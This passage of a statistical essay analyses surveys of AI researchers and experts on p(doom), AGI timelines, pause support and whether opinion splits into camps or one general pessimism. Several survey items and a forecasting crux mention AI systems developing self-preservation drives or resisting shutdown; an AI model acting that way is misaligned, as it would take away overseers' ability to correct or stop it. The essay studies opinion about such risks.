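| 2038 | -0.68 | -0.46 |

The averages of the two halves are +0.18 and -0.46 in both cases, so they can't be used on their own to tell the cases apart. Under the smooth trend, people who expect AGI in 2032 and people who expect it in 2034 differ by about a fifth of a point, which is too little to call a split. People who expect it in 2028 differ from those who expect it in 2032 by twice as much, but the cut puts them in the same half.

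Because the overall average is close to zero, at -0.14, even a weak correlation could put the two halves on opposite sides of zero. A correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for 3% of the variance, would be enough. The word "substantially" in the write-up suggests a stronger relationship than this, but not necessarily a different kind of relationship.

Splitting the sample in two also wastes data, because it treats answers as different as 2033 and 2045 as the same. In the example, it reduces the correlation from 0.4 to 0.32 and loses about as much precision as dropping 21 of the 59 respondents. A scatter plot would be better, or at least averages for four or five ranges of years. Two factions would show up as a flat stretch, a drop and another flat stretch.

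The meaning of a negative score is also somewhat unclear. The critic of the Summit's guest list suspected that some attendees imagined the total budget growing and voted for more of everything, while others assumed it was fixed, so that more for one problem meant less for another. Someone in the second group could rate misaligned AI at -1 and still consider it the biggest risk. One attendee said that all the problems deserved far more support and that their own answers mostly reflected which ones were neglected.

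### Preferences that cross the lines

Most of the Summit's attendees agreed on other questions. Forty-three of the 59 (73%) wanted more or much more work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, and the average score was +0.78. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-term future good and not just prevent catastrophe, averaged +0.51.

The 43-person majority on human takeover is too big to come from only one side of either question, so worry about AI-assisted dictators isn't what divides the people at this meeting. The median p(doom) was 25%, so at most 29 people were above it and at most 29 below. At least 14 of the 43 therefore had a p(doom) of 25% or less, and at least 14 had one of 25% or more. By the same reasoning, at least 14 expected AGI in 2033 or earlier and at least 14 in 2033 or later.

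Attendees also chose up to three sub-fields they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research ranked 10th of 14, with 15% choosing it.

This doesn't fit aog's map very well. The Summit's critics thought it mostly drew people with the Constellation outlook, which aog associates with prosaic technical work. Yet the attendees put advocacy at the top and technical research near the bottom. The question was about additional resources, so they may well think technical research is important but already well funded. Still, people who campaign for a pause clearly aren't the only ones who want more advocacy.

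The survey didn't offer a pause as an option, so it is less useful on the strategy over which aog's two scenes are supposed to differ most. One attendee wrote that they would have made a slowdown, pause or moratorium a separate category and given it "much more".

### P(doom) and preferred strategy

Whether someone should support pausing AI development depends on how much they think a pause would reduce the risk, compared with its downsides, rather than on their p(doom) alone. Suppose one researcher has a p(doom) of 60% and thinks a pause would lower it to 58%, because some country would carry on in secret. Another has a p(doom) of 10% and thinks a pause would lower it to 4%. If they agree about the downsides, the less pessimistic researcher has three times as much reason to support a pause.

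A person's P(doom) limits how much risk they can expect a pause to remove. Someone at 0.1% can expect a reduction of at most a tenth of a percentage point. We should therefore expect almost nobody with a very low P(doom) to want a pause for this reason, and more disagreement among people with higher estimates. If so, P(doom) and support for a pause should correlate well in a sample with many sceptics and poorly among safety researchers, whose estimates are mostly high enough for a pause to be worth discussing.

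Field's survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics, comes closest to testing this. Respondents chose their preferred timeline from four options, ranging from "We should never build AGI" to building more powerful systems as fast as possible. Field reports that these preferences correlated strongly with views on how serious AI risk is, and that this correlation was among the strongest in the data. People who wanted AGI soon also tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it.

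Only 9% of respondents were safety researchers, so the result mostly describes other people. Safety researchers agreed much less than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (an average of 1.6 against 3.3), and they mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". If those differences between professions were the only source of the correlation, and were about equally large on both questions, it would be below 0.2, but Field's diagram includes only correlations of at least 0.25. The relationship must therefore exist within the professions too, as you would expect in a sample with many sceptics. The survey measured agreement with statements about risk rather than p(doom), so it can't show whether the relationship holds among people whose p(doom) is between 10% and 60%.

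Grace and colleagues asked AI authors which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. The paper's main text doesn't relate these answers to estimates of extinction risk, but the totals limit how closely the two can match. On one wording of the extinction question, 51% put the risk above 10%. Even if that group included everyone who preferred slower progress, another 16% of researchers put the risk that high and preferred the current speed or faster.

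The totals also point to a mixture of views that doesn't fit the camps. In the same survey, 70% said society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Since 39% preferred faster progress, at least 9% of researchers must have wanted both. If the two opinions were unrelated, the overlap would be about 27%. These figures are rough, because Grace and colleagues asked many of their questions of random subsets of respondents, but the overlap is unlikely to be zero.

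People can agree on priorities even when their p(doom) differs by a factor of eight, as it did between the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters. Participants also divided an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among several threats to humanity, and Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share. That makes sense because choosing between causes means comparing them, and the superforecasters as a whole thought extinction from nuclear weapons even less likely than extinction from AI (0.074% against 0.38%). The result doesn't cover how to spend the money within AI, where a pause campaign and an interpretability lab might compete for it.

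The nearest evidence on working at AI companies is Bensinger's 2021 survey, in which all six OpenAI respondents gave lower estimates of p(doom) than all five from MIRI. People with a low p(doom) may be more willing to join a company, or people who join one may come to worry less. Some pessimists also join the companies because they expect the dangerous systems to be built there, and a correlation between p(doom) and employer would not show their reasons.

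The 2026 panel was asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. These answers are forecasts, so they don't show whether the experts would support such a restriction. To learn how p(doom) affects support for a pause, researchers would have to ask respondents for p(doom) twice, once as things stand and once assuming a pause happens. The difference between the two answers would probably predict support much better than either answer alone.

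## Does one general pessimism lie behind the answers?

When people with short timelines also have a high p(doom), they may have reasoned from one to the other, or they may be gloomy about AI in general and answer both questions accordingly. In *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022), Jeffrey Heninger, then at AI Impacts, suspected the second explanation. He suggested that people first decide how bad things look, either as a number or as a vague feeling of "doominess", and then base their answers to specific questions on that. He thought they should instead answer the specific questions separately, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and work out p(doom) from those.

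### The geoengineering survey

The idea came from a survey by Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger, published in 2019, that asked climate experts about geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to counter warming, for example by reflecting sunlight. The survey covered 723 people from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). Dannenberg recalls in *The future of geoengineering* that the two researchers expected the most worried experts to be the most open to geoengineering. Instead, experts who expected severe global damage and had little faith in efforts to cut emissions supported it less.

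Heninger found this backwards too, since people who think the current plan is failing should want to look at other plans. He guessed that these experts had a general sense of climate doom, which made them pessimistic about the damage, emissions cuts and geoengineering.

But another result from the same survey doesn't fit his guess. Experts who expected heavy damage in their own country were more open to geoengineering. If a single factor produced all the answers, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings. Global pessimists opposed geoengineering, so support for it would need a negative loading. Expecting heavy damage at home is also a pessimistic answer, so it should go with opposition too. Adjusting for global pessimism wouldn't explain the result, because under a single factor the remaining relationship would still be negative. General pessimism may have influenced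 these experts, but something else, probably self-interest, must have outweighed it.

Opposing geoengineering may not even be the pessimistic answer. One reader of Heninger's essay pointed out that opposing something differs from thinking it won't work, and suspected that some climate scientists oppose geoengineering because it might work and reduce the pressure on governments to cut emissions. Another thought that people who favour one solution see the alternatives as competition. A third objected that no climate policy solves the whole problem, so geoengineering should complement the others.

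If the idea about competing solutions holds for AI, people who are hopeful about technical alignment work should be pessimistic about regulation, and vice versa. If general pessimism lies behind the answers, people should be hopeful about both or about neither.

### Nine questions about AI

Heninger wondered whether something similar was happening in AI alignment, and listed nine questions that bear on doom. Two are about the technology: how soon AGI will arrive, and how hard the "takeoff" will be, meaning how abruptly AI becomes far more powerful after that. Four are about alignment:

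- whether two similar systems of values would be similarly good, or whether a small error would ruin everything
- how hard it is to teach values to an AI
- how hard it is to make an AGI "corrigible", so that it lets people correct it or shut it down
- whether simple alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones

Another question asks how likely extinction is if nobody solves alignment. The remaining two ask how hard it would be to design good governance for research that makes AI more capable, and how hard it would be to enforce that governance.

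Some answers should go together, but people disagree about which ones. Heninger's example is Paul Christiano, who seems to think that short timelines go with a slow takeoff, because gradual progress lets AI speed up research earlier. Other people might think that AGI will resemble humans, and so aligning an AI should be about as hard as aligning a government. Someone who expects AGI to be very unlike humans has no reason to link the two. Heninger would therefore be surprised if all nine answers went together, and would take that as a sign of a general factor.

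As an exercise, he also proposed choosing "doomy" or "not doomy" at random for each question and trying to describe a plausible future with that combination. Only two of the 512 possible combinations have the same answer to all nine questions.

A moderate correlation would still make such people fairly common. Suppose each question divides respondents into a gloomier half and a more hopeful half. If the answers were unrelated, about one person in 256 would be in the same half on every question. If a normally distributed factor made each pair of answers correlate at 0.33, about one person in ten would be, and at 0.5, one in five. So anyone in the field could know several people who are gloomy about everything, even if general pessimism explained only a third of the variation in each answer.

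### Heninger's evidence

Heninger admitted that he had no good evidence. He had a "vague impression" that many people's answers to the nine questions were correlated.

He also spot-checked three pairs of questions in the 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers. Each pair combined a question about when human-level AI would arrive with one about the probability of a particular outcome: technological progress being ten times faster two years later, AI being vastly smarter than humans within two years, or human extinction because people lose control of the AI. The answers did not look correlated in any of the pairs.

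This is weak evidence against a general factor. All three pairs involve timelines, so they couldn't show whether views on governance correlate with views on teaching values to an AI. Heninger doesn't report correlation coefficients, and a correlation as weak as the Summit survey's -0.25 is easy to miss by eye. He also thought the survey he analyzed was probably irrelevant because its respondents weren't safety researchers. They might have been using several detailed models of the future, or none at all.

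### Good reasons for answers to agree

Some readers thought Heninger had underestimated how much the answers should agree. In the LessWrong discussion of Heninger's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argued that timelines, takeoff speed and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated", and was surprised that people's views weren't more correlated already. He reasoned that the easier AGI is to build, the sooner it will arrive and the more suddenly AI will improve on the way there. A short timeline and a fast takeoff both leave people less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes, so p(doom) should be higher. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's point that a slow takeoff brings AGI forward by speeding up research, but thought this effect was too weak to reverse the overall relationship.

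Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, argued more broadly that several of the nine questions are different ways of asking about the same underlying model, so anyone with a coherent model will give related answers. Having many separate arguments doesn't mean that every combination of conclusions makes sense. This is a good reply to the exercise with random combinations, because many of the 512 futures may be ones nobody should believe in.

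Gao then answered all nine questions, and not all the answers were gloomy. Gao leaned towards short timelines, mostly assumed a fast takeoff, expected corrigibility to be hard and put the risk of extinction above 90% if alignment isn't solved. But Gao didn't expect teaching values to an AGI to be hard, and thought that designing good governance would be relatively easy if you ignored enforcement. Gao also thought that simple alignment failures were already happening, but didn't expect people to learn enough from them. The answers seem to come more from a detailed model than from a mood, but Gao is only one person and had just read an essay about the danger of answering from a mood.

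Gao added that a community good at finding the truth should converge on most questions, leaving only a few "cruxes" (disagreements that other disagreements depend on). Those cruxes could produce correlations if many other answers depend on them. Convergence alone wouldn't, because a question that everyone answers the same way can't correlate with anything.

The most useful reply came from Richard Korzekwa, also of AI Impacts, who separated the gloomy beliefs that one model of AGI explains from those it doesn't. In this model, current research leads by default to AGI, with relatively little warning. Someone who believes this has good reason to expect short timelines and a fast takeoff, and to think that alignment is hard, that a failed first attempt would be disastrous and that coordination is difficult. Korzekwa thought the model might well be true. But he couldn't see why it should lead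 people to the following beliefs:

- "Warning shots", meaning smaller AI disasters, won't improve anyone's behaviour at all.
- Someone will pour resources into building AGI even if others make a serious effort to prevent it.
- Narrow AI, built for particular tasks, hardly matters strategically.
- The cost of computing power will keep falling at about its current rate.

Korzekwa had the impression that people often also hold these beliefs in a way the model doesn't explain. The model explains why someone might think institutions can't coordinate because AGI will surprise them, but not why someone might think they can't coordinate at all. He noted that believing everything is hard to align, including institutions and civilisations, could at least partly explain these extra beliefs, but he found the case for strong correlations "iffy". Kokotajlo replied that the four extra beliefs should correlate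 only mildly with timelines and takeoff, and that someone should measure the correlation.

Suppose answers within each of Korzekwa's two sets correlate at 0.4. If answers from different sets also correlate at 0.4, a single factor is enough to describe both sets. If they correlate at only 0.1, factor analysis would find two dimensions that correlate at about 0.25, and "general pessimism" would be a poor name for either. The belief about computing costs isn't an ideal test item, though, because cheaper computing is a good reason to expect AGI sooner.

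### Four explanations of correlated answers

Finding one strong factor wouldn't prove Heninger right, because several processes could produce it. For example, people may share a causal model, as Kokotajlo and Gao argue.

They may also be answering from a mood or a single strong impression. Heninger mentions two related biases. In the halo effect, one good or bad belief about a person or brand leads someone to believe other things of the same kind about them. In mood affiliation, someone judges an argument by how it affects the mood around an issue instead of on its merits. He thought the general factor of doom felt less emotional than these, since the people he had in mind had detailed arguments for their very bad or very good futures.

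Temperament is another possible explanation, since some people may expect the worst about everything. Finally, people may learn their views on different questions from the same friends, writers and colleagues. If newcomers who trust a blogger on timelines also adopt that blogger's views on governance, the two sets of views will be correlated even if neither implies the other.

These explanations make different predictions:

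| Explanation | AI questions with no logical link | Dangers that have nothing to do with AI | After news that bears on one AI question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared causal model | Unrelated | Unrelated | Only logically connected answers change |
| Mood or halo effect | Correlated | Unrelated, if the mood is only about AI | Unconnected answers change too |
| Temperament | Correlated | Correlated | Answers may change, but the same people remain the gloomiest |
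| Learning from the same people | Correlated if the source has views on both | Correlated if the source covers them | Answers follow the source's reaction to the news |

Factor analysis of the correlations from one survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose people's views on how hard AGI is to build affect their views on takeoff, which in turn affect their views on whether anyone could correct a mistake in time. If each link produces a correlation of 0.6 and there are no other links, the first and last views correlate at 0.36. A single factor with loadings of 0.6, 1 and 0.6 reproduces all three correlations exactly. Someone could label this factor "doom", but its loading of 1 on the takeoff view means it is identical to that view.

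Surveys could better distinguish these explanations. To test for mood, researchers could ask half the respondents for p(doom) before the specific questions and the other half afterwards. If people answer from a general impression, giving p(doom) first should probably make their other answers fit it more closely. To test for shared sources, they could ask respondents whose views they rely on. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people disclose this whenever they give timelines, and says that discussions of p(doom) would probably benefit too. If the correlations nearly disappeared among people who rely on the same source, and the group averages differed between sources, social learning would be the likely explanation. However, respondents may not know where their views came from.

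The best test would be to ask the same people again after important news. The AI Impacts surveys are a crude version of this. Machine-learning researchers' timelines became much shorter between 2022 and 2023, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome didn't change. If one general pessimism were behind both answers, both should have changed. But the surveys didn't follow the same individuals, and news about AI's abilities may have excited some researchers and frightened others.

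Field's survey also raises a doubt about the shared causal model. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal makes power useful, which is central to many arguments for AI risk. Their opinions still correlated. Some may have known the idea under another name, but many of the experts probably didn't get their opinions from a detailed model of how AI would go wrong.

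### Pessimism about other dangers

Heninger also wanted to know whether people who are pessimistic about one field tend to be pessimistic about others. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence, because participants estimated several kinds of risk. Their estimates were "highly correlated across topics", according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. Views about AI alone don't explain this very well, although AI could make the other dangers worse, for example by helping someone design a pathogen.

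*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) interprets the pattern as general optimism and pessimism, and as a sign of bias. It points out that participants' concern about AI was related even to their answers on a catastrophe that seems to have little to do with AI. It suggests that the experts are more likely to be too pessimistic than the superforecasters are to be too optimistic, because superforecasters find out when their optimistic forecasts fail, while experts may never get such feedback.

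That argument is now somewhat weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters' feedback doesn't seem to have given them an advantage on these questions, though being right about the next three years doesn't show that someone is right about 2100.

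Some of the correlation may come from how people use numbers. Someone comfortable writing 0.01% can use it for every danger, while someone who rarely goes below 1% will look more pessimistic about all of them. The ratio of specialists' estimates to superforecasters' was nearly the same for AI and for nuclear war. The AI experts' figure for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. One commenter on the announcement noted that the experts' figure for extinction from nuclear war was 7.4 times as high (0.55% against 0.074%). General pessimism could also produce similar ratios, so we can't use them to tell the two explanations apart.

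Shared sources could also explain part of it. The same commenter quoted the tournament report's finding that about 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruists tend to worry about AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together, so their presence could make the estimates correlate across topics. But the experts weren't just repeating the movement's best-known numbers. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at 0.1%, less than a fifth of the experts' figure for extinction alone.

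Another commenter favoured temperament as the explanation and suggested giving the participants personality tests. They guessed that people worried about AI would score higher on openness to unusual ideas and on neuroticism, which they linked to a general sense that the world is dangerous. They thought this would explain why the most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators but disagreed so much about extinction. That is possible if temperament matters most where there is little evidence. But someone who expects the worst about everything should be at least somewhat gloomier about the near future too. Also, in the AE Studio survey, the best predictor of support for a pause was how much people valued liberty.

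General pessimism is harder to reconcile with the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group's median odds of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were about 200 times the sceptics'. Its median odds of a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years were only about one and a half times the sceptics', so the sceptics mainly doubted that AI would do so much damage so soon.

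### Would one pessimism mean two camps?

Nobody seems to have published a factor analysis of AI safety researchers' views, so the strength of any general factor in those views is unknown. AE Studio's anonymised answers would allow a first attempt, but its survey wasn't designed to ask logically unrelated questions, which Heninger's test requires.

General pessimism is a matter of degree, so even if someone found a strong general factor, it would not prove that the field is divided into doomers and optimists. Someone who is moderately pessimistic in general should give moderately gloomy answers throughout, and most people could be in that position. Many people would probably still take a strong factor as proof of a divide. Heninger came close to this when he saw Bensinger's 2022 chart of public figures' estimates as weak evidence both for a general factor and for the idea that most people's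 p(doom) is near 0 or 1.

Two camps can produce strong correlations just as a continuum can, so the distribution of p(doom) is more informative. If Heninger is right, p(doom) is nearly a direct measure of the general factor, and any split into two camps should be visible in its distribution. Neither the Summit survey nor Bensinger's 2021 survey gives good evidence of such a split. A strong general factor would therefore suggest that safety researchers lie along a single continuum, at least if the people in those surveys are typical.

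If one factor explained most of the variation in researchers' answers, including their answers about how a catastrophe would happen, there would also be less reason to divide them into camps like Ngo's MIRI and structural-risk groups. Those camps differ on that question, and such differences would have to be small.

Answers to Heninger's nine questions could settle whether respondents form two camps. If the answers correlated at 0.33 because respondents formed two equal camps, with no correlation within either camp, the camps would be 4.2 standard deviations apart on the sum of the nine answers. Even a survey of 60 people would probably show a gap that wide.

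## Do studies that look for groups of respondents find them?

Several studies of opinion about AI report groups of respondents, although none sampled only AI safety researchers. Field's survey is the most relevant to the argument about doomers. According to its abstract, AI experts "cluster into two viewpoints", with one group seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other seeing it as an uncontrollable agent.

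### Tools and agents

Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of the people contacted had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey.

Respondents first said how well they knew four machine-learning concepts and four AI safety concepts. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read one of four randomly assigned articles, and rated the statements again. To write the statements, Field had a language model extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI researchers, and reworded the nine most common. The averages in the table are from before respondents read the article.

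| Statement | Viewpoint, according to Field | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | Neither | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients, whose welfare matters | Neither | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | Neither | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
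| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | Neither | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
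| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field has a reasonable case. People who hold one of the tool beliefs tend to hold the others and to want AGI sooner. Views also vary with knowledge of AI safety. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Among those who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

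The articles changed few minds. Respondents reacted similarly to a dramatic scenario of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner and an ordinary WIRED story that didn't mention AGI. Field takes this as further evidence of distinct worldviews. Field compares these worldviews to AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's contrast between an "engineering" approach that starts from today's systems and a "philosophy" approach that reasons about very advanced ones.

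### Do the experts form two groups?

The main evidence for the two viewpoints is Field's network diagram, which connects statements rather than people and leaves out the weaker correlations. Field reports no analysis that sorts respondents into groups or tests for a gap between them.

The correlations Field gives in full are modest. Field describes the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about as "highly correlated with other beliefs", but its correlations with seven of the other statements are between 0.22 and 0.33 in size, and its correlation with the statement about moral patients is almost zero. Even at a correlation of 0.33, one answer accounts for only 11% of the variation in the other. The belief correlates about as strongly (0.28) with knowing about Markov random fields, a technical topic in machine learning.

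Many experts hold beliefs from both viewpoints. 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. The two beliefs are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

Most experts also avoided the extremes when Field asked when we should build AGI. 42% answered "eventually, but not soon" and 28% answered "soon, but not as fast as possible", while 23% wanted to go as fast as possible and 7% never wanted AGI. The experts who chose the two moderate answers could still form separate camps.

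Field's data would allow a better test. The reported significance levels imply that about 81 people rated the statements. If the five tool and agent statements correlate at 0.3 only because there are two camps of equal size, the camps will be about 2.9 standard deviations apart on the sum of the five ratings. The distribution of that sum should then have a visible dip in the middle.

The link with familiarity is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. Field correlated knowledge of three safety concepts with the five tool and agent statements. The strongest of the 15 correlations was -0.30, between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing we can always turn AIs off. Knowledge of the concepts had almost no relation to whether respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (correlations from -0.06 to 0.09). Field suggests that some experts are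 sceptical because they don't know the literature, but the link could also run the other way, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read it.

### Seven safety researchers

This survey of AI experts can't show much about factions within AI safety. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, and apparently only seven of those rated the statements, because all nine of their average ratings are multiples of 1/7 (1.86 is 13/7 rounded, for example). If a quarter of the field belonged to some camp, we would expect one or two of its members among the seven. Most of the safety researchers also came through a single program, the ERA:AI fellowship.

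Adding these seven to a sample of other AI experts also strengthened the correlations. The seven disagreed much more than the other experts with the statements that AGI is too far away to worry about and that the risks are overstated. Without this difference, the correlation between responses to the two statements would be about 0.25 instead of 0.33.

The tool and agent viewpoints don't match the "prosaic" and "doomer" labels either. In this sample, safety researchers came closest to both labels. They were the most worried group, and also the most likely to think that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, which is the assumption behind prosaic alignment in its original sense.

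### Two groups chosen in advance

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" in which 11 "skeptical" and 11 "concerned" forecasters worked together to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (which paid for the project) and by other people in effective altruism.

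The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the other side's arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

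The institute found some evidence against the idea that the two sides simply hadn't understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. They disagreed about four main things:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed humans in all relevant areas
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human will remain difficult even for advanced AI
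- how well society will respond to the dangers

The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually does. The concerned participants thought about what humans had done to other large mammals, and were more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", which were mostly questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% and the chance of some event at 20% might expect to lower their risk estimate to 6.2% if the event happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two estimates average 25%.

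One of the best cruxes was what METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems, would find before 2030 about AI's ability to act autonomously, including by resisting shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. So most of the disagreement will probably remain until well after 2030, unless the participants missed a much better question.

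*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, later presented the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration. The data files in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository have a "Camp" column, but it records only the group the institute had assigned each participant to.

Choosing people from the extremes creates a gap in the sample whether or not the population has one. Suppose opinions follow a single bell curve, and a study recruits only from the lowest and highest quarters. The two groups' averages will be about 2.5 standard deviations apart, and the sample will include nobody from the half of the population whose views lie in between.

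We know that some people hold views in between, because the institute had met them the year before. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI, which is between the two groups' medians on any scale and fairly close to the midpoint in log-odds. (The tournament asked only about extinction and the later study also counted an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, but this probably makes little difference.)

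The definition may also have affected who counted as a skeptic. "Unrecoverable collapse" meant, for example, that fewer than a million people would remain for a million years. One reader of the results thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, but otherwise agreed with the concerned group. Someone who mainly fears that AI will take permanent control but leave humans alive could give a low probability and be counted as a "skeptic".

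Some participants objected to the labels. One person in the sceptical group put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because they considered themselves concerned about the risk too. Another thought policymakers should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". Grouping participants by p(doom) would separate these two from the concerned participants, but grouping them by their views on policy might not.

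One of the institute's findings does fit the idea of camps. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. If people follow their peers, separate social circles could come to hold different beliefs. The institute, however, thought it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence.

### Four classes of American adults

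In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used latent class analysis, a method that, unlike Field's, groups people. They applied it to the answers 5,255 US adults gave to nine questions about AI in a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024. For six of the questions, people rated their concern about problems such as biased decisions, impersonation and lost jobs, from "not at all" to "extremely". The others covered excitement about AI, trust in AI to make important decisions, and regulation.

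They found four classes, shown here from least to most concerned:

| Class | Share | Typical answer about the six problems | Trust in AI for important decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, but "not at all" or "not too" concerned about half the time | 38% trust it, the most of any class |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" | 46% distrust it |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" | 68% distrust it |
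| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" | 79% distrust it |

Rafe and colleagues conclude that the classes differ in kind, not just in their level of concern, but the table makes this hard to believe. Three of the four classes correspond to the top three options on the answer scale, and the fourth covers most of the rest. Latent class models tend to divide a continuum this way. Some of the pattern may not be about AI, because people often tick the same box for each question in a list of similar ones.

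The statistics don't show that there are four groups either. The model's BIC score kept improving as Rafe and colleagues added classes, up to the seven they tried. We would expect this from a continuum in a large sample, because each added class divides the continuum more finely. They had sensible practical reasons for choosing four. The improvements became smaller after that, and the fifth class would have contained only 1.5% of people.

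The four-class model assigns people to classes with high certainty, with an entropy of 0.819, just above the usual standard of 0.80. But someone who answers "very concerned" six times is easy to classify even if many people hold views on either side of theirs.

The model's assumption that answers are unrelated within a class also failed, for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. Among the Concerned Pragmatists, for example, people who worried more about one problem may have tended to worry more about others, as they would on a continuum. Rafe and colleagues plausibly attribute the failures mainly to questions that share an answer format. They didn't compare their classes with a factor model or with a hybrid of classes and factors, though they recommend trying hybrids.

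Their best evidence for a difference in kind comes from a question about driving. The Moderate Skeptics had the least favourable view of AI drivers compared with human ones, although two other classes were more worried about AI. On a four-point scale where higher numbers favour humans, they averaged 2.64, compared with 2.42 for the Extreme Alarm class and 2.32 for the AI Ambivalent. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to distrust, saying that the Moderate Skeptics had the second-highest level. But in their figures, both of the more worried classes distrusted AI more, so distrust doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal is small, though it may be real.

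On the other driving questions, people in the Extreme Alarm class were also the most worried about speeding, aggressive driving, drunk driving and phone use while driving. Those dangers have nothing to do with AI, so the pattern is consistent with some people being more easily alarmed than others, or more inclined to choose the strongest answer.

Rafe and colleagues cite a well-known precedent, a 2009 study that divided Americans into six groups by their views on climate change. They say it showed that apparently normal distributions of opinion break down into distinct segments. But a continuum often produces a single bell curve too, and researchers can divide one into six segments even if it has no natural boundaries. The segments may still be very helpful for deciding what to say to whom, which was their main purpose in both studies.

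### Five classes of AI scientists

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) used latent class analysis on a survey of people closer to the field, scientists at US institutions who had published on AI. The survey ran in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. About 8% responded, and 2,199 of them were eligible for the analysis. They rated how likely AI was to benefit the economy, national security, health and the fight against terrorism, and how likely it was to harm equality, personal liberty, jobs and the balance of power.

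This time the classes aren't just different amounts of worry. Bao's five classes combine views about risks and benefits in different ways. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a later analysis by Bao and two colleagues, apparently of the same survey, which used latent profile analysis instead. The names of the classes are nearly the same, but some of their sizes are very different:

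| Class | Risks | Benefits | Share in Bao's 2022 analysis | Share in the later analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 41% | 40.9% |
| Supportive | Low | High | 23% | 20.6% |
| Sceptical | High | Low | 21% | 9.5% |
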